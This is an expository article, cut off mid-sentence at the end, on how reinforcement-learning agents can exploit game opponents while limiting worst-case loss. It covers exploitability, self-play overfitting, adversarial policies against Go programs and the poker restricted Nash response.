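# Adapting safely to unfamiliar opponents in competitive reinforcement learning

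## What it means to adapt safely to an opponent

Safe adaptation is a problem in both game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent in a competitive game can usually earn more reward by studying its current opponent and adjusting its play to suit. This is risky because play that fits one opponent's weaknesses tends to have weaknesses of its own, which another opponent (or the same one after a change of plan) can exploit. An agent adapts safely if it gains some of this extra reward while limiting what it could lose to any opponent. Much of the research uses poker, and some later work uses simulated robots.

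The agent whose play changes is the ego-agent. Its estimate of how the opponent acts in each situation is its opponent model.

### Games, policies and the game value

Most of this work concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule for choosing actions given what the player has seen so far. The rule can involve chance, and often must. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gives the classic example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who follows any deterministic rule loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out.

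A Markov game (also called a stochastic game) models play over many steps. It has a set of states, and in each state both players choose an action at the same time. The state and the two actions together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each player tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Littman's example is a toy soccer match on a four-by-five grid, where each player moves one square or stands still and scores by carrying the ball into a goal. A clever defender can block any deterministic attack forever, so the attacker has to randomise here too. With only one player, a Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

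Poker also has hidden cards, so a poker strategy assigns probabilities to actions at each information set. An information set is the situation as the player sees it, which consists of the player's own cards, the public cards and the bets so far.

How good is a policy, if its earnings depend on who is sitting opposite? Game theory's answer is to judge it by its result against the worst possible opponent. Write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the payoff that the ego-agent expects when it plays strategy $\sigma$ and the opponent plays $\tau$. By the minimax theorem, which Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, restates, a single number $v$ satisfies

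$$v = \max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) = \min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\tau).$$

This number is the game value. The left-hand expression is the highest payoff the ego-agent can guarantee itself, and the right-hand one is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. An equilibrium strategy is one that guarantees $v$ against any opponent. When both players use one, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time.

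A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given $\tau$. Equilibrium play does not try to find it. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012, originally 2005) calls the equilibrium approach pessimistic because it in effect assumes an optimal opponent, while human players and even the best programs have quirks that a rival could exploit to win money.

### Gain and exploitability

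Two quantities describe the bargain. The gain of a strategy against a particular opponent is what it earns above the game value, and its exploitability is how far it falls below the game value against the opponent that answers it best:

$$\text{gain}(\sigma,\tau) = u(\sigma,\tau) - v, \qquad \text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau'} u(\sigma,\tau').$$

An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines exploitability as the amount a best-responding adversary wins above its own game value. In a zero-sum game, this equals the amount the agent's payoff against that adversary falls below the agent's game value.

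Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Uniform play averages 0 against this or any other opponent. Always playing paper wins against rock 50% of the time and loses to scissors 25% of the time, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. This is the best response, since always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25. It has a gain of 0.25, but its exploitability is 1 because an opponent who switches to always playing scissors would beat the ego-agent every round.

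The ego-agent can also exploit the opponent partially, by playing paper with probability $q$ and uniformly otherwise. It then earns $0.25q$ a round from the rock-heavy opponent. The opponent's best response is still scissors, against which the agent loses $q$ a round. An agent that accepts a worst-case loss of 0.2 a round can set $q = 0.2$ and earn 0.05. Whether the bet is good depends on how far the agent trusts its opponent model. If the opponent keeps to the rock-heavy pattern in four rounds out of five and plays scissors in the fifth, the agent breaks even, whatever the value of $q$. If the opponent switches to scissors more often than that, the agent would do better to stay at equilibrium.

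Plain mixing does not give the best trade-off here between payoff and exploitability. If the agent instead moves all its probability on scissors to paper, it plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and scissors never. This earns 1/6 a round against the rock-heavy opponent at an exploitability of 1/3, while the mixture with the same exploitability ($q = 1/3$) earns 1/12. So how an agent departs from equilibrium matters as well as how far it goes. The restricted Nash response, a method poker researchers introduced in 2007, computes good compromises of this kind.

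The same two quantities apply to games with many steps, where the second is easier to overlook. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a Markov game with two states that alternate whatever the players do. In the first state, the players show coins, and the row player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ. In the second, the row player's first action gives it 0 or 3 and its second action gives it 2 or −1, depending on the column player's choice. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Starting from the coin state, the game value to the row player is 4.737. If, in both states, the row player chooses its first action 80% of the time and the column player chooses its first action 25% of the time, the row player earns 6.711. This is a gain of 1.974 over the game value, so the row player appears to play well.

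It doesn't. A column player who best responded to the same policy would hold the row player to −1.263 (this follows from the payoffs just given), so the policy's exploitability is 6, about three times its gain. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in general, the return from a match measures the pair of policies and not either one separately. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to benchmarks. It warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and measures exploitability with an exact best response instead.

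Published exploitability figures need some care because conventions differ. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) note in *StratFormer* that OpenSpiel, a widely used software library of games, reports the sum of both players' exploitabilities, so they halve it to get the figure per player.

Exploitability is also hard to measure in practice, because it requires finding the best response to the ego-agent, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. Researchers instead train an opponent, called an exploiter, solely to beat the ego-agent's current policy. An exploiter that has learned imperfectly will miss some weaknesses, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

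Small games avoid this problem. The usual choice is Leduc hold'em, a miniature of real poker that Southey and colleagues constructed with a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. After a betting round with raises of 2 chips, the dealer turns up one public card, and a second betting round follows with raises of 4. Each round allows at most two bets. If nobody folds, the rules in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) award the pot to a player whose private card matches the public card, or otherwise to the player with the higher card, and equal cards split it. The game has only 936 information sets, so a computer can calculate best responses and exploitability exactly.

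### Opponents who stay fixed and opponents who learn

Suppose the opponent never changes its policy $\tau$. From the ego-agent's side the opponent is then just part of the environment. Write $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ for the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the ego-agent plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$. Averaging over the opponent's actions gives

$$T_{\tau}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} \tau(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

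and the same averaging works for the rewards. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán states the consequence exactly: its optimal policy is a best response to $\tau$. Any single-agent learning method will do. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the game has become a slot machine with three levers that pay 0, 0.25 and −0.25 on average, and the agent only has to find the good one. An opponent with a memory, say one who repeats whatever won last time, changes little as long as the ego-agent can observe that memory and treat it as part of the state. If it can't, the problem becomes one of acting under partial information, which is harder but still a single-agent problem.

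The reduction fails when the opponent also learns, because the averaged probabilities and rewards shift while the ego-agent is still estimating them. The lever that yielded 0.25 yields −1 once the opponent has moved to scissors, and the agent's record of past rounds no longer describes the game it is playing. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a moving learning target and notes that guarantees from the single-agent case no longer hold. For instance, Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Its proof of convergence assumes that the environment stays the same, and neither more data nor better tuning makes that assumption true when the opponent is learning.

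Adapting can be unsafe even in the easy case of a fixed opponent. A single-agent method that works perfectly there learns a best response, which in the example is the strategy with an exploitability of 1. The agent's reward rises throughout training and does not reflect how exploitable the strategy is.

### Two senses of "safe"

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, require an ego-agent to do well against the specific opponent it is meeting and, throughout adaptation, to stay competitive against any other possible opponent, including one that is itself still changing. They call the second requirement safety. Ganzfried had earlier defined safety exactly for two-player zero-sum games. In the terms of *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), a strategy is safe if it guarantees at least the game value $v$, and $\epsilon$-safe if it guarantees at least $v - \epsilon$.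 An $\epsilon$-safe strategy therefore has exploitability of at most $\epsilon$, and playing paper with $q = 0.2$ is 0.2-safe.

These are statements about expected payoffs. A safe poker strategy can still lose a good deal of money over an evening of bad cards.

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "safe" usually means that the agent obeys a constraint, such as never entering a forbidden set of states. One tool for this is the shield, a filter that overrides any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of staying within bounds. Garrido-Merchán explains that a shield is the solution of a game in which the environment is the adversary, and that the designer solves it by working backwards from the forbidden states. The two fields therefore share some mathematics, but they guarantee different properties. A robot could respect every limit on force and speed and still lose every match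 to an opponent who has learned its habits. Zero exploitability would not rule out physical harm either, since the robot might damage itself to avoid losing. When an agent adapts to opponents, the relevant meaning of "safe" is that its worst-case loss is limited.

### Why two players and zero-sum payoffs

The definitions above depend heavily on the minimax theorem. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) states that in a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria yield the same value, and any worst-case optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any worst-case optimal strategy for the other. A player can therefore compute an equilibrium strategy alone and rely on it without knowing which equilibrium strategy the opponent has picked.

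None of this holds in general for games with more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to zero. Ganzfried uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, both get 0. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1. But against an opponent who always goes straight, a driver using this strategy expects −1.9, whereas a driver who always swerves never gets less than −1. In each of the two other equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours him, both go straight and get −10, even though both are playing equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried notes that an equilibrium strategy in such games can have an arbitrarily low payoff, and that maximising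 the worst-case payoff instead is likely to be far too conservative.

Finding an equilibrium also gets harder. It takes polynomial time in a two-player zero-sum game, but the general problem is PPAD-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Ganzfried extends exploitability to games with several players by defining it as the most that any one player could gain by switching strategy alone. This still measures how close a set of strategies is to equilibrium, but it no longer guarantees any player a minimum payoff, which was the reason for calling a low-exploitability strategy safe.

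## How agents trained against one opponent fail against others

An agent that trains against one opponent until it wins reliably can lose to almost any other opponent, including much weaker ones. This happens for three main reasons. First, a best response is extreme even when the opponent's flaw is tiny. Second, the agent gets no practice in situations that its training opponent never produces. Third, two agents that learn together can specialise against each other.

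### Why a best response is extreme

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent plays rock with probability $\tfrac13+\delta$, and paper and scissors with probability $\tfrac13-\tfrac{\delta}{2}$ each. Always playing paper then earns

$$\left(\tfrac13+\delta\right)-\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)=\tfrac32\,\delta$$

a round, while always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors loses $\tfrac32\delta$. So paper is the only best response for every positive $\delta$, however small. Against an opponent who plays rock 34% of the time and the other two throws 33% each, it gains 0.01 a round. Its exploitability is 1, exactly as it was against the opponent who played rock half the time. A smaller flaw means a smaller gain, but the risk stays the same.

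This happens because the expected payoff is a weighted average of what each action earns:

$$u(\sigma,\tau)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u(a,\tau).$$

The expected reward of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the rewards of its actions, so it can only be a best response if the actions it mixes tie for the highest reward. A learner that maximises reward against a fixed opponent therefore gains nothing by keeping any probability on actions that earn less against that opponent, even though that probability protected it against other opponents.

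Errors in the opponent model make this worse. Suppose an agent watches 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors by an opponent that plays each throw with equal probability. It will see each throw about 33 times, give or take 5, and one throw will nearly always look slightly too common. The best response to that record is to play a single throw every time, which has a true gain of 0 against this opponent and an exploitability of 1. More data will shrink the apparent bias, but the best response will still be a single throw unless the bias is exactly zero. In 2007, poker researchers reported the same brittleness in strategies computed against a model of one opponent.

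### No practice where the training opponent never goes

In games with many steps, a policy can also be bad simply because nothing ever trained it. Let $d(s)$ be the expected (discounted) number of times that state $s$ comes up when the ego-agent plays $\sigma$ against $\tau$, and let $r_\tau(s,a)$ be the average reward for action $a$ there. The ego-agent's total reward is

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \sigma(a\mid s)\,r_\tau(s,a).$$

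A state with $d(s)=0$ adds nothing to this sum, so training does not directly optimize what the policy does there. If the policy is a neural network, its choices in such states depend on how it generalizes from the states it has visited. These choices may be sensible or terrible without affecting the training reward.

In Littman's grid soccer, an attacker trained against a defender that never leaves the top two rows would learn to run along the bottom and would score every time. If a new defender entered the bottom rows, the attacker might do anything, because it never met a defender there in training. Its play in those states need not be a good response to any opponent, whereas the extreme strategy in rock-paper-scissors is the best response to some opponent.

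*PoolFlip* (2025) describes training defenders in a cyber-defence game against fixed, rule-based attackers, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The defenders learned to beat the attacker they trained on, but typically failed against the others. Training against the attackers one after another does not reliably fix this, because each new best response can change the policy a lot, regardless of what later opponents will do.

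### Fixed opponents compared with self-play

The usual alternative to a fixed opponent is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself. Two recent studies compare them directly.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents to play a four-player card game in which each player starts with 13 cards and the first to get rid of them wins. Each agent trained for 5,000 batches of 64 games. Some trained against their own current policy, some against a mixture of current and earlier saved versions (checkpoint self-play), and others only against "Smart", a deterministic rule-based player that tries to save its best cards and combinations. In the tests, each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of the same opponent, so an agent of equal strength would win 25%.

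With PPO, the agent trained only against Smart won fewer games than either self-play agent, even when playing Smart. It won 37.8% of those games, compared with 40.6% for the agent from checkpoint self-play and 43.5% for the agent from current self-play. The order was the same against a simpler rule-based player (55.4%, 61.6% and 64.8%) and against random play (83.9%, 88.7% and 90.1%).

The agent that specialised in Smart was the worst of the three against Smart because it hadn't found a best response. Patwa hypothesises that a deterministic opponent keeps steering the game through the same few situations, so the agent explores too little to learn to play well. A self-play opponent improves as the agent does and keeps exposing the agent's current mistakes.

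That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. In current self-play, the agent learned from the decisions of all four players, whereas against Smart it learned from only one seat, so it had far less data per game. Each figure also comes from a single training run. With 1,000 test games, chance moves each win rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so the small gap between the two kinds of self-play is weak evidence that one is better. When Patwa replaced PPO with a method that estimates the value of each action from final scores, current self-play still came first, but the agent trained against Smart did better than the checkpoint self-play agent against all three opponents.

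In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They trained two specialists on tic-tac-toe and two on Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with three cards. In each pair, one specialist trained through self-play and the other against a fixed opponent. The fixed tic-tac-toe opponent chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 100 possible continuations per move. The fixed Kuhn poker opponent played an exact equilibrium strategy.

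They then tested all four models on six games, including Leduc hold'em and two versions of the cooperative card game Hanabi. A score of 0 is the worst performance observed, and higher scores are closer to the theoretical optimum. Where there are two scores, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second.

| Test game | Tic-tac-toe specialist, self-play | Tic-tac-toe specialist, fixed opponent | Kuhn specialist, self-play | Kuhn specialist, fixed opponent |
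|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 | 69.85 / 25.50 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 | 79.04 / 22.49 | 76.19 / 15.64 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 | 44.98 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 | 27.60 / 12.70 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 | 63.94 / 62.10 | 0 / 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 | 29.35 | 0 |

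Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents trained against fixed opponents overfit. The evidence is clear for the Kuhn specialist, whose fixed-opponent version scored lower throughout, even in Kuhn poker. Results for the tic-tac-toe specialist are more mixed, as its fixed-opponent version did better on four of the ten scores: tic-tac-toe from both seats, and Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em when moving second.

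The agent's lead at tic-tac-toe is partly due to familiarity, because one of its two test opponents was the program it had trained against. The rest of the table measures how well skill carries over to other games, rather than to other opponents in the game the agent knows. The zeros in the last column are hard to interpret, because a model that gets the worst observed result in every other game, including a cooperative one, may have lost something more basic than strategy, such as the ability to format its moves correctly.

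The Kuhn result suggests that training against a stronger opponent does not solve the problem. Many strategies earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so a learner has little to learn from playing it. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained against a uniformly random opponent could settle on always playing rock, which would lose nothing on average until the agent faced a different opponent.

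### Two learners who specialise against each other

Self-play has its own kind of failure, in which agents keep up with each other while getting worse against all other opponents. Singh (2026) calls this competitive overfitting in *Territory Paint Wars*.

Singh built a game on a ten-by-ten grid, where two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time and paint the tiles they step on. Instead of moving, an agent can lock its tile so that the other can never repaint it. The agent with the most tiles after 250 steps wins. Both agents learned by PPO, each with its own network. After 84,000 episodes, the first version won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random. Singh traced this to five faults in the implementation. One was a bonus for locked tiles that the program gave again at every step, which outweighed every other reward.

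With those faults fixed, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random player at episode 8,000. Singh continued the training, and by episode 12,000 its win rate had dropped to 21.6%, lower than the faulty first version's. Neither agent had trained against the random player.

Meanwhile, Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout. A researcher would normally watch this number, but it could not have shown the problem because it compares the two policies only with each other. It stays near 50% whether both get better at the game in general or both drift into habits that only work against their partner. A high self-play win rate isn't reliable evidence of general skill either. In a separate run without one of the fixes (scaling all the network's inputs to the same range), Pink was beating Green in 97–100% of recent games by episode 8,400, yet the finished agent won only 12.6% of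 games against random play.

Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies, but it is safer to say that each policy suited its partner and that neither was a good way to win the game. If the game is treated as a two-player zero-sum game, Singh's description can't be right, because the game is symmetric and an equilibrium strategy would win at least about half the time against any opponent, including the random player. However, the agents also collected rewards for painting and locking tiles during training, so the rewards they maximised did not sum to zero.

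To fix this, Singh replaced Green with the random player in 20% of training episodes, a one-line change to the code. The result was a large improvement. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Pink averaged 77.1% against random play at episode 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range from 55.7% to 93.9%.

After the change, Pink had met the random player in a fifth of its games, so it was no longer an unseen opponent. The 77.1% therefore shows that Pink stopped forgetting how to beat a random player, but it is little evidence of how Pink would do against a third kind of opponent. The collapse was also seen in only one run of one game. Singh's advice to test self-play agents regularly against an outside opponent still holds, but a random player is easy to beat, and an agent that does so comfortably can still be highly exploitable.

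### Adversarial policies

A harder test is to freeze the finished agent's policy and train an adversary against it. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with ordinary reinforcement learning, against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, learned to collapse on the ground instead of blocking, and the runner fell over because its policy could not cope with the adversary's body positions.

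Much stronger agents are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it at settings where it plays better than any human. Their adversaries were poor Go players that won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

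Most of these wins came from what Go researchers now call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets the victim to form a group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds the group while the victim fails to respond to the threat. Amateur players can easily learn to anticipate this attack.

The attack needs only limited access to the victim. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it runs the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, without seeing the network's weights. Because the victim, here the ego-agent, stays fixed, the adversary's task reduces to a single-agent learning problem, as it would against any fixed opponent.

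Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small fraction of self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack (0.08% from December 2022, a few tenths of a percent later). KataGo learned to handle the original adversary well. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the strongest version from the end of 2023. One won 65% of games with a variant of the cyclic attack. Another won 91% with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training this second adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

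The developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. Another cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move, where about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

The second defence was an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the improved victim or reached its computing limit. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to play ordinary Go. By the end, it beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games when the victim examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early starting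 point, without any practice against the intermediate victims. It used less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, and won 81% of games when the final victim examined 512 positions per move. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the game value is 0, so this result would put the victim's exploitability at 0.62 or more out of a possible 1.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is designed to pick out local patterns, with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional level but still lost to cyclic attacks. They therefore consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent that is always as strong as the program and evaluates positions the same way may never push it to examine the positions in which it misjudges a group.

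I find the second defence the most worrying of the three results because the victim did what it was trained to do. It beat every opponent it had practised against, but the next one found another version of the same weakness. The variants look nearly identical to a human, differing mainly in the size and place of the loop and the stones inside it. What the victim learned about one variant did not reliably carry over to the next.

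Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers attacks in settings with more than two parties and reports that retraining the victim on the attack does not defend it well. It singles out PATROL, which treats defence as a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. PATROL tries to balance resisting attack with doing the main task well. According to the study, it can work when one victim faces one adversary in a zero-sum game, but its theory doesn't cover settings with several parties. The researchers are presenting a new attack, so they have some interest in finding existing defences weak, but their assessment fits the general pattern that guarantees get much harder to obtain with more than two players.

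### Self-play against past opponents

If self-play fails because the opponent is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to bring back old opponents.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an agent can fail when it trains only against the latest version of its opponent. If the opponent plays rock, the agent learns to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, the agent switches to rock, and the opponent switches to paper. Each new policy beats the one before it but loses to an older one that training no longer includes. The agent appears to improve at every stage but can repeat this cycle forever.

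In fictitious self-play, each agent learns a best response to the mixture of strategies its opponent has used so far, weighted by how often each occurred, rather than to the opponent's latest strategy alone. Once that history contains rock, paper and scissors in similar amounts, no single throw wins much against it. The idea comes from fictitious play, a procedure from the early 1950s. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. Her result applies only to the averages, so a player's latest strategy can still be extreme. The proof also assumes exact best responses, which deep reinforcement learning does not provide.

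There is a practical problem as well. As the history grows, the agent spends more and more of its time on old opponents it already beats easily. Patwa offers this as the reason why checkpoint self-play did slightly worse than current self-play in Big 2, where training was short. Prioritised fictitious self-play deals with it by choosing the difficult opponents more often. Let $\rho(i,e)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, of the learning agent $i$ against an old opponent $e$ from the pool $\mathcal{E}$. The agent meets $e$ with probability

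$$P(e)=\frac{f(\rho(i,e))}{\sum_{e'\in\mathcal{E}} f(\rho(i,e'))},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^2.$$

Suppose the pool holds three opponents, against whom the agent scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent meets the easy opponent in about 1% of these games, the medium one in 23% and the hard one in 76%. If the agent starts to forget how to beat the easy opponent, its score against that opponent drops and it meets that opponent more often.

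Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to train three simulated drones to catch a fourth in a net. The pursuers score $1-t/\tau$ if they catch the evader at time $t$ in an episode of maximum length $\tau$ (here a duration, not a strategy). They score 0 if they crash or the evader escapes, and 1 if the evader crashes. The evader's score is 1 minus theirs. This scoring keeps each side from wasting practice on opponents that mostly crash by themselves.

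Each side played half its training episodes against the latest opponent and half against opponents the formula picked from the pool. Once the side in training scored well enough against the whole opposing pool, the program stored a frozen copy of that side's policy and switched to training the other side. Each side trained for five billion steps, and the whole process took about five and a half hours on one graphics card.

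For comparison, Gavin and Bronz also trained one team of pursuers only against a rule-based evader, which moves away from the pursuers and the walls, and another team always against the latest evader. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which each team caught four of the evaders.

| Pursuers trained against | Rule-based evader | Evader trained only on rule-based pursuers | Evader from latest-opponent self-play | Evader from prioritised self-play |
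|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based evader only | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Latest evader only | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Latest evader and prioritised pool | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The team that had trained on a single fixed opponent caught that opponent 65.2% of the time and the best evader 3.5% of the time. Against the best evader, the pursuers alone crashed in 84.3% of episodes. Self-play against the latest evader helped a good deal, and the pool helped much more. In the bottom row, the last figure is for an evader from the team's own training, and the other three are for evaders that were new to the team.

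These results are from simulation only, with no obstacles and an evader that had to stay in a small central region. The pool-trained pursuers were also more skilled, catching the evader from latest-opponent self-play 93.3% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the team that had trained with it. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement is robustness to unfamiliar opponents and how much is skill.

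Other researchers have built pools differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of defences, describes a scheme in which a robot swarm first learns alongside an agent that disturbs it, then trains against a pool of such agents weighted by performance. *PoolFlip* adapts policy-space response oracles, a method that adds a best response to the pool in each round and calculates which mixture of the pool to train against next. Some researchers also use pools to teach an agent how to adapt to new opponents.

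### What a pool cannot guarantee

A pool is limited to the opponents that a person or a training process has put in it. The drone study tested its pursuers against at most eight kinds of evader, all fixed before the test, and did not train a new evader to beat the finished pursuers. Tseng and colleagues did run that kind of test in Go. The victim of the nine-round arms race would have looked almost invulnerable if they had tested it only against opponents it had already trained against.

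Good results against a pool of opponents, even a large and varied one, don't bound an agent's worst-case loss. Training a new exploiter against the agent gives better evidence, but that training can get stuck before it finds a weakness. In the arms race, three of the intermediate victims seemed to resist the adversaries that had trained against them, but the ninth adversary then beat all three.

These methods all aim for a single policy that does well against every opponent. Like an equilibrium strategy, such a policy scores lower against a weak opponent than it could. To score higher, the agent has to depart from its robust policy once it has seen who it is playing. If it does this by training on that opponent alone, it ends up with a brittle best response again, however varied its earlier training was.

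## Poker, 2007: assuming the opponent follows the model only part of the time

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) developed a compromise for poker between trusting an opponent model completely and ignoring it. Their method, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model only part of the time. They first measured how badly ordinary best responses do against opponents other than the one each was designed to beat.

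### Best responses that beat only their target

Their game was two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear during the hand, and bets have a fixed size. They reported winnings in millibets per hand (mb/h), where a millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, the bet size in the first two betting rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h. Differences between good players are much smaller, and confirming an edge of 10 mb/h takes over a million hands.

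The full game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, too many to compute an exact best response, so they worked in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has about $6\times10^{9}$ states. To model a program, they typically watched it play five million hands against a player that called and raised at random. They counted how often the program took each action at each information set of the simplified game, and used those frequencies as the opponent model. Where they had no observations, the model always called. They then computed the best response to the model and tested it in the full game.

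The best responses to seven programs each beat their own target, but four of them lost to every other program in the test. The most extreme was the best response to A60, a failed experiment from earlier research. It won 2,170 mb/h against A60 but lost to each of the other seven programs by 305 to 701 mb/h. The best responses to the other six targets all lost to A60, by 48 to 557 mb/h, even though an approximate equilibrium strategy called CFR5 beat A60 by 93 mb/h.

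A best response could win noticeably less against an opponent that was only similar to the one it was built for. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 mb/h against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 mb/h won by the best response to S1239 itself.

### A game with two copies

Suppose an agent has a model of last year's version of a program. It expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the old way and the rest in some way it can't predict. Johanson and colleagues turn this belief into a game:

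1. Make two copies of the original game. In one, the opponent must follow the model throughout. In the other, the opponent may play however it likes.
2. Put a chance move at the start, which sends play to the first copy with probability $p$ and to the second with probability $1-p$. The ego-agent does not see the result.
3. Merge the ego-agent's matching information sets in the two copies, since it can't tell them apart. It must therefore use the same strategy in both.
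4. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The ego-agent's part of it is the restricted Nash response.

The probability $p$ is called the pin probability. At $p=0$, the model has no effect and the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. At $p=1$, the result is a best response to the model.

In the second copy, the opponent does best by playing whatever hurts the ego-agent most. Writing $\hat\tau$ for the opponent model, the restricted Nash response is therefore the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

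$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\tau)+(1-p)\min_{\tau'}u(\sigma,\tau').$$

The first payoff is the game value plus the gain, and the second is the game value minus the exploitability. Since the game value is a constant, this is the same as maximising

$$p\cdot\text{gain}(\sigma,\hat\tau)-(1-p)\cdot\text{exploitability}(\sigma).$$

So the agent accepts an extra unit of exploitability only if it brings at least $(1-p)/p$ units of gain, which is one unit at $p=0.5$ and a ninth of a unit at $p=0.9$.

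So for any $p$ above 0, no strategy with the same exploitability or less can gain more against the model, because such a strategy would have a higher total. Johanson and colleagues prove this as their main theorem. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling had proposed searching for such strategies directly by fixing the exploitability and maximising the gain, but this was feasible only for very small games such as rock-paper-scissors. The two-copy game needs only an ordinary equilibrium solver, and each poker response took less than a day to compute on a single processor. In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) made the computation faster in smaller games by sampling only the relevant parts of the game tree, and also applied their method to limit hold'em.

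There is also a simple bound. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and a gain of at least zero, so it scores at least zero in the expression above, and the restricted Nash response must do at least as well. Therefore

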